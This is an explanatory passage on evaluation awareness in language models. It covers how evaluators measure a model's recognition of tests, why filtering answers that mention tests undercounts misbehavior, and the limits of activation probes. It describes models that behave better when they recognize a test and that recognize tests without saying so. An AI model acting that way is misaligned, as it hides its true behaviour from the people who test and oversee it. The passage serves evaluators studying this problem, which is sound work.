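The team can't fully prevent the model from recognizing tests, but it can try to measure how often this happens in every run. After the model has answered, the team copies the conversation into a new session and asks whether it came from a test. These follow-ups count toward the query budget, so doing one for every test query would halve the number of test queries. If the team ran 160 test queries and followed up on a random 40 of them, it would stay within its budget and could still detect a rise in recognition as large as the one from 12.5% to 45.5%.

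It also needs the same figure for ordinary conversations, because models sometimes mistake those for tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison using unprompted mentions of being tested. It finds that, apart from tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, mentions in one set of safety tests were about as common as in real use. But as the Opus results show, a model that rarely mentions being tested may still recognize a test, so it is safer to ask the model as well.

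Removing the answers that mention a test does not adequately correct the measured rate. In the earlier illustration, a model that recognized 45.5% of tests had a measured misbehavior rate of 5.9%. If it mentioned a test in 2.3% of its answers, removing those would raise the rate only to 6.0%, still far below the true rate of 10%. The remaining queries may also differ from the removed ones in difficulty or topic.

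With access to a model's activations, evaluators could check whether it recognizes a test without asking it, but current methods are not reliable enough to replace the other measures. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the activations of six open models. At its best layer, it separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. However, its scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test (correlation below 0.19). This doesn't show which measure was wrong, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

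Donnelly and colleagues tried to settle this with an experimental model that marks its answers when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. They tested ten simple classifiers, 22 readings from a method that translates activations into words, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None could reliably predict the mark, even though the experimental model relied on obvious cues.

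Activations have been more useful for detecting drift itself. When Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, its activations shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, but its answers showed no effect until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the answers also shifted steadily. Reasoning seemed to override the altered tendencies, and Kaplan found no sign that the model was hiding bad intentions. Outside teams rarely get to see activations, but they can ask the same questions with reasoning on and off if the provider lets them adjust the amount of reasoning.
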